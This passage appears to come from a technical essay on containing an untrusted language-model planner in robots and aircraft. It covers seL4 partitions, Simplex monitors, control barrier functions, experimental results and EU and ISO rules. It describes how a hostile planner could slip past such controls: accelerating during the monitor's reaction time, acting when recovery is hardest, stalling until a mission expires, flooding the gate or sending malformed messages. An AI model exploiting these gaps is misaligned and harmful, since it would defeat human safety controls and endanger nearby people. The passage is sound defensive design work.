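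Configuration is another source of error. A system of this size contains tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and one stray capability for the motor link would let the planner bypass the gate even if every theorem about the kernel held. The project therefore used CAmkES, a tool that generates the configuration from a diagram of the components, along with a proof that the two match, but a person still has to draw the diagram correctly.

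### Where to put the planner

Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised user may give the aircraft any command, including one that destroys it. That makes sense for a military pilot, but with a language-model planner, whether the design helps depends on where the planner runs. If the model ran at the ground station with the operator's keys, the helicopter would treat its every command as legitimate. If it ran in the camera's position, a hostile output would have to get past the mission software and the geofence.

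One part of the project did check authorisation. The helicopter uses STANAG 4586, a NATO protocol that gives each ground station a level of control. One level might allow a station to operate the camera, and a higher one to set waypoints. The team modelled these rules and verified that the aircraft would not act on a message from a station whose level was too low. A planner with only camera-level control could not change the route, whatever reasons it gave.

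A similar layout for the hospital robot would put the planner's software, the Wi-Fi and the camera's image processing in one partition. The gate, the operator's signed mission and the cryptographic keys would go in a second partition, the only one holding a capability for the link to the motors.

The gate must still read the planner's messages, which gives an attacker a way to reach it. DARPA attributes a significant share of successful attacks to faulty parsers, the routines that convert incoming data into a form a program can use. A planner that cannot write to the gate's memory might still send a malformed message that makes the gate overwrite its own memory. The message format should therefore be as simple as possible, for example a fixed-length message with one number each for the action, the object and the place. The HACMS quadcopter took a similar approach, and its developers proved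 that it drops any malformed or unauthenticated message.

Work on this approach continues. Collins Aerospace (2025) reports an initial integration of seL4 with its mission software for aircraft. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) adds both seL4 and runtime monitors to existing drones. seL4 isolates components so that an attacker can't exploit one to reach another. The monitors are needed because isolation doesn't recognise harmful behaviour that uses only permitted messages.

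### Simplex: deciding when the trusted controller takes over

When a gate refuses a command, the system needs an alternative action, especially if the robot is already moving. The Simplex architecture provides a second controller for this. Lui Sha described the idea in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Crenshaw (2008) summarises Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

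Sha illustrates the Simplex design in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with the example of sorting a list. Suppose a programmer has a slow sorting program with a proof of correctness and a fast one without. The system runs the fast program first, allows it only to reorder the items, and checks that the result is in order. If the check fails or the fast program runs out of time, the slow program sorts the list, so the final result is always correct whatever the fast program does.

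A robot's commands are harder to check, because often nobody can say whether a particular command is right. Simplex checks something easier, which is whether the trusted controller could still bring the machine to safety after the command. The capable but untrusted controller may continue as long as this is true; otherwise, a monitor switches control to the trusted one. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example in service. Its sophisticated flight software should keep the aircraft within limits that a simpler controller, based on the older 747's, can handle.

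Sha lists three conditions. Faults in the untrusted part must not be able to corrupt the trusted part, the trusted part must run on time, and it must work correctly whatever the untrusted part does. Partitions can meet the first condition and help with the second.

The monitor also needs a rule for handing control back. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) requires the trusted controller to keep control for a minimum time, because switching rapidly between two stable controllers can make a machine unstable.

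### A braking example

Suppose a robot drives straight towards a wall at speed v. The trusted controller can brake with deceleration a, and a reaction time t passes before the brakes take hold. The robot travels v·t during the reaction time. It then needs v/a seconds to stop, at an average speed of v/2, and covers another v²/(2a). The trusted controller must therefore take over when the distance to the wall is still at least

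d = v·t + v²/(2a).

At 1 metre per second, with a deceleration of 1 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, the stopping distance is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 metres. At 2 metres per second it is 0.4 + 2 = 2.4 metres. The reaction time has to include the wait for the next sensor reading as well as the delay in the brakes.

The formula assumes a steady speed until the brakes take hold, but a hostile planner would use that time to accelerate. If the robot can speed up at a rate b, the distance becomes

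d = v·t + b·t²/2 + (v + b·t)²/(2a).

If b is also 1 m/s², the robot travelling at 1 m/s needs 0.94 metres instead of 0.7. A monitor using the simpler formula would switch 24 centimetres too late.

The surroundings matter just as much. On a slippery floor that halves the deceleration, the simple formula gives a stopping distance of 1.2 metres. On a good floor, the robot takes 1.2 seconds to stop. A person walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers 1.8 metres in that time, so the trusted controller needs 2.5 metres of clearance. A loaded excavator is harder to stop than a robot that can simply brake, because it needs a planned stop that controls its load.

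A control barrier function gives a more gradual version of the same rule. It is a function h of the robot's state that is zero or positive throughout the safe region and negative outside it. A filter allows only commands that keep dh/dt ≥ −αh, where α is a positive constant, so the closer the robot is to the edge of the region, the more slowly it may approach it. For a robot at distance x from the wall, ignoring reaction time, a suitable choice is h = x − v²/(2a), the distance that would remain after full braking. The condition then limits the acceleration u to at most a(αh/v − 1). If v is 1 m/s, a is 1 m/s² and α is 2 per second, the robot may accelerate at up to 1 m/s² when it is 1.5 metres from the wall. At 1 metre it may only hold its speed, and at 0.5 metres it must brake fully. The filter changes the planner's command only as much as the condition requires, whereas Simplex replaces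 the command.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes three drawbacks of the filter. For some robots, it has to solve a difficult optimisation problem in every control period and may not finish in time. Near the edge of the safe region, it can switch on and off rapidly, which wears out the motors. Finding a valid function for a complicated robot with limited motor power is also an open problem.

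### Simplex around a neural network

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (September 2025), Nesti, Salamini and colleagues combined Simplex with isolation on two real machines, each with a neural network as its capable controller. They separated the network from the trusted software using CLARE, a hypervisor (software that runs several virtual machines on one computer). CLARE runs directly on the hardware and gives each side its own processor cores, memory and devices.

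| | Inverted pendulum | Scout Mini rover |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | AMD Zynq UltraScale+ chip on a ZCU102 board | The same family of chip on a Kria KR260 board |
| Untrusted side | Linux and the neural network | Linux, the neural network, camera and internet link |
| Trusted side | Small real-time operating system, position sensors, motor | Cut-down Linux, laser scanner, motors |
| Trusted controller | Brings the pole back upright | Limits the speed, then stops |
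| Control period | 4 milliseconds | 100 milliseconds |

For the pendulum, the researchers calculated a region from which the trusted controller could always bring the pole upright. An index of the pole's position runs from 0 at the centre of that region to 1 at its edge. The monitor switches to the trusted controller when the index reaches 1 and back to the network when it falls to 0.1. When someone pushed the pole hard, the network made matters worse, and the trusted controller took over and recovered.

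The monitor checked the pendulum's current state but did not predict the effect of the next command. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that one bad command could carry the pole beyond recovery between two checks. They omitted the prediction to save computing time, since their estimate of the recoverable region was conservative and the problem never occurred in their tests. Omitting it is reasonable for a faulty network but less so for a hostile one, which would send the most damaging command when the pole was hardest to recover.

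The monitor divides the space in front of the rover into zones. As an obstacle gets closer, the speed limit falls from about 3 metres per second, the rover's maximum, to 1.5 and then to 1. The rover stops in the nearest zone, and a person must approve its restart. These zones prevented a collision when the researchers drove the rover at a wall at close to top speed. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor issued a stop command within 100 milliseconds.

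The researchers also simulated an attack by doubling the network's speed commands. The rover weaved along the corridor and came near the walls, but the monitor slowed it down and it reached the end without a safety stop. The researchers say this might not count as a proper cyber-attack. Nobody tried to break out of the untrusted virtual machine, so the experiment tested the monitor but not the isolation. The evidence for the isolation comes from the hypervisor's design.

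The rover's design shows how easily a trusted component can come to depend on an untrusted one. The corridor was only about two metres wide, so the researchers made the zones at the sides smaller to avoid constant stops, on the grounds that the network never requests more than 1 metre per second. But that limit is part of the untrusted side, and their own simulated attack removed it. A design that has to withstand a hostile network should size every zone for the fastest speed the motors can reach. The rover's trusted side also ran Linux and ROS 2, which is far more code than seL4 and far harder to verify.

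Isolation added little delay, with more than 99% of messages making the round trip between the two sides in 10 microseconds or less. A more common drawback of Simplex is that the monitor takes over too early, because engineers can usually prove recovery from only part of the region where it is possible. Jäger and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem on a delivery robot that must stay within a metre of its path. They prepared several trusted controllers and calculated in advance where each could recover on gentle and sharp bends. The monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average to check a command, and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. The robot stayed within its safety limits both when the researchers injected faults and when a learned controller drove it.

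### From collisions to mission limits

The rover's monitor applied the Simplex rule only to collisions. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, June 2026) extended the rule to cover a car's mission as well. Its monitor stores the checkpoints the car must pass, its destination, the areas it must avoid and its remaining fuel. Before the car carries out a command, the monitor predicts the next few steps. If the car would become unsafe or could no longer finish the mission, the monitor rejects the command, and a simple fallback controller slows the car and keeps it in its lane.

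The researchers tested this in simulation by injecting faults into the planner's commands, with 108 runs for each monitor.

| Monitor | Missions completed | Runs that entered a forbidden area |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 31% |
| Simplex, driving safety only | 44% | 31% |
| Mission rules, present state only | 44% | 29% |
| Driving safety and mission rules, with prediction | 73% | 15% |

The ordinary Simplex monitor made no difference to mission success because the car could usually follow the faulty commands safely. Checking the mission rules without prediction didn't help either, since by the time the car had broken a rule it was often too late to recover. Likewise, a monitor that reacts only on contact with a wall is too late to prevent the collision.

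The new monitor still failed in 30 runs. The fallback controller had taken over at some point in all of them, and 24 also included a driving-safety failure. The fallback controller can only slow the car and keep it in its lane, so it cannot find another route to a missed checkpoint. The monitor also rejected about 8% of acceptable commands in fault-free runs with the prediction length that the researchers recommend. The faults were random or placed at awkward points on the route, and no attacker was searching for commands that the monitor would miss.

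This kind of monitor could address a weakness in AuthGuard-R, whose proofs allow a hostile planner to wait in the corridor until the mission expires. If the nurses' station is 300 metres away and the trusted controller can drive there by itself at half a metre per second, the drive takes ten minutes, so the monitor must hand over control by 14:20 for medicine due at 14:30. This is the same calculation as for braking, with time in place of distance. However, the trusted controller must then be able to navigate a hospital, which makes it much harder to verify than one that only stops.

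### What isolation leaves exposed

Isolation protects the gate's code and stored data from the planner, but it doesn't make the gate's sensor data correct. The rover's laser scanner is connected directly to the trusted side, so a compromised network could not forge its readings the way Dorzhiev forged scans on a ROS 2 topic. But a laser scanner may miss a glass door, and an attacker in the corridor can move real objects. Similarly, the worst the red team could do from the helicopter's camera partition was send false data, and the mission software had to judge whether the data made sense.

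A kernel with no faults will still protect a faulty policy, so isolation would not have added the battery condition that AuthGuard-R lacked. Fisher and colleagues similarly note that a formal proof holds only if its assumptions do, and that it may guarantee less than the user needs.

The planner may also be able to slow the gate without altering it, by flooding it with requests or competing for the processor and memory. CLARE can limit this by reserving memory bandwidth for each side. A gate needs a cap on the number of requests it accepts, and the trusted controller should bring the robot to a safe state if the gate stops responding.

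### What the law and standards require

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, will explicitly require protection against tampering. Under its corrected text, it applies from 20 January 2027, so in December 2026 manufacturers still work under the 2006 Machinery Directive.

Annex III of the regulation requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental and intentional corruption. Connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not create a hazard. The machine must record evidence of any intervention in its safety-critical software. Where appropriate to the circumstances and risks, control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to cause a hazard.

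None of these provisions requires a separate partition or computer, so a manufacturer could try to comply with signed software and access controls alone. But a safety function would be hard to call adequately protected if a planner on the same computer could gain root access and switch it off.

Another provision is close to an authorization check. It prohibits machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that operate with some autonomy from acting beyond their defined task and movement space. Whether this covers a language model whose weights stay fixed after delivery is debatable. The manufacturer would also define the task in general terms, so the rule would not necessarily limit a robot to one errand that an operator has signed.

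ISO 10218:2025, the revised international standard for industrial robots, has one part for the robot and another for the installation around it. It covers cybersecurity where an attack could affect safety, and it sets reliability requirements for safety functions. Manufacturers often meet these requirements with a dedicated safety controller, but the standard does not require separating an AI planner from the safety functions. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding, so it has no legal date of application of its own. It applies to robots in industrial settings, so it would cover a factory arm but not the hospital's delivery robot.
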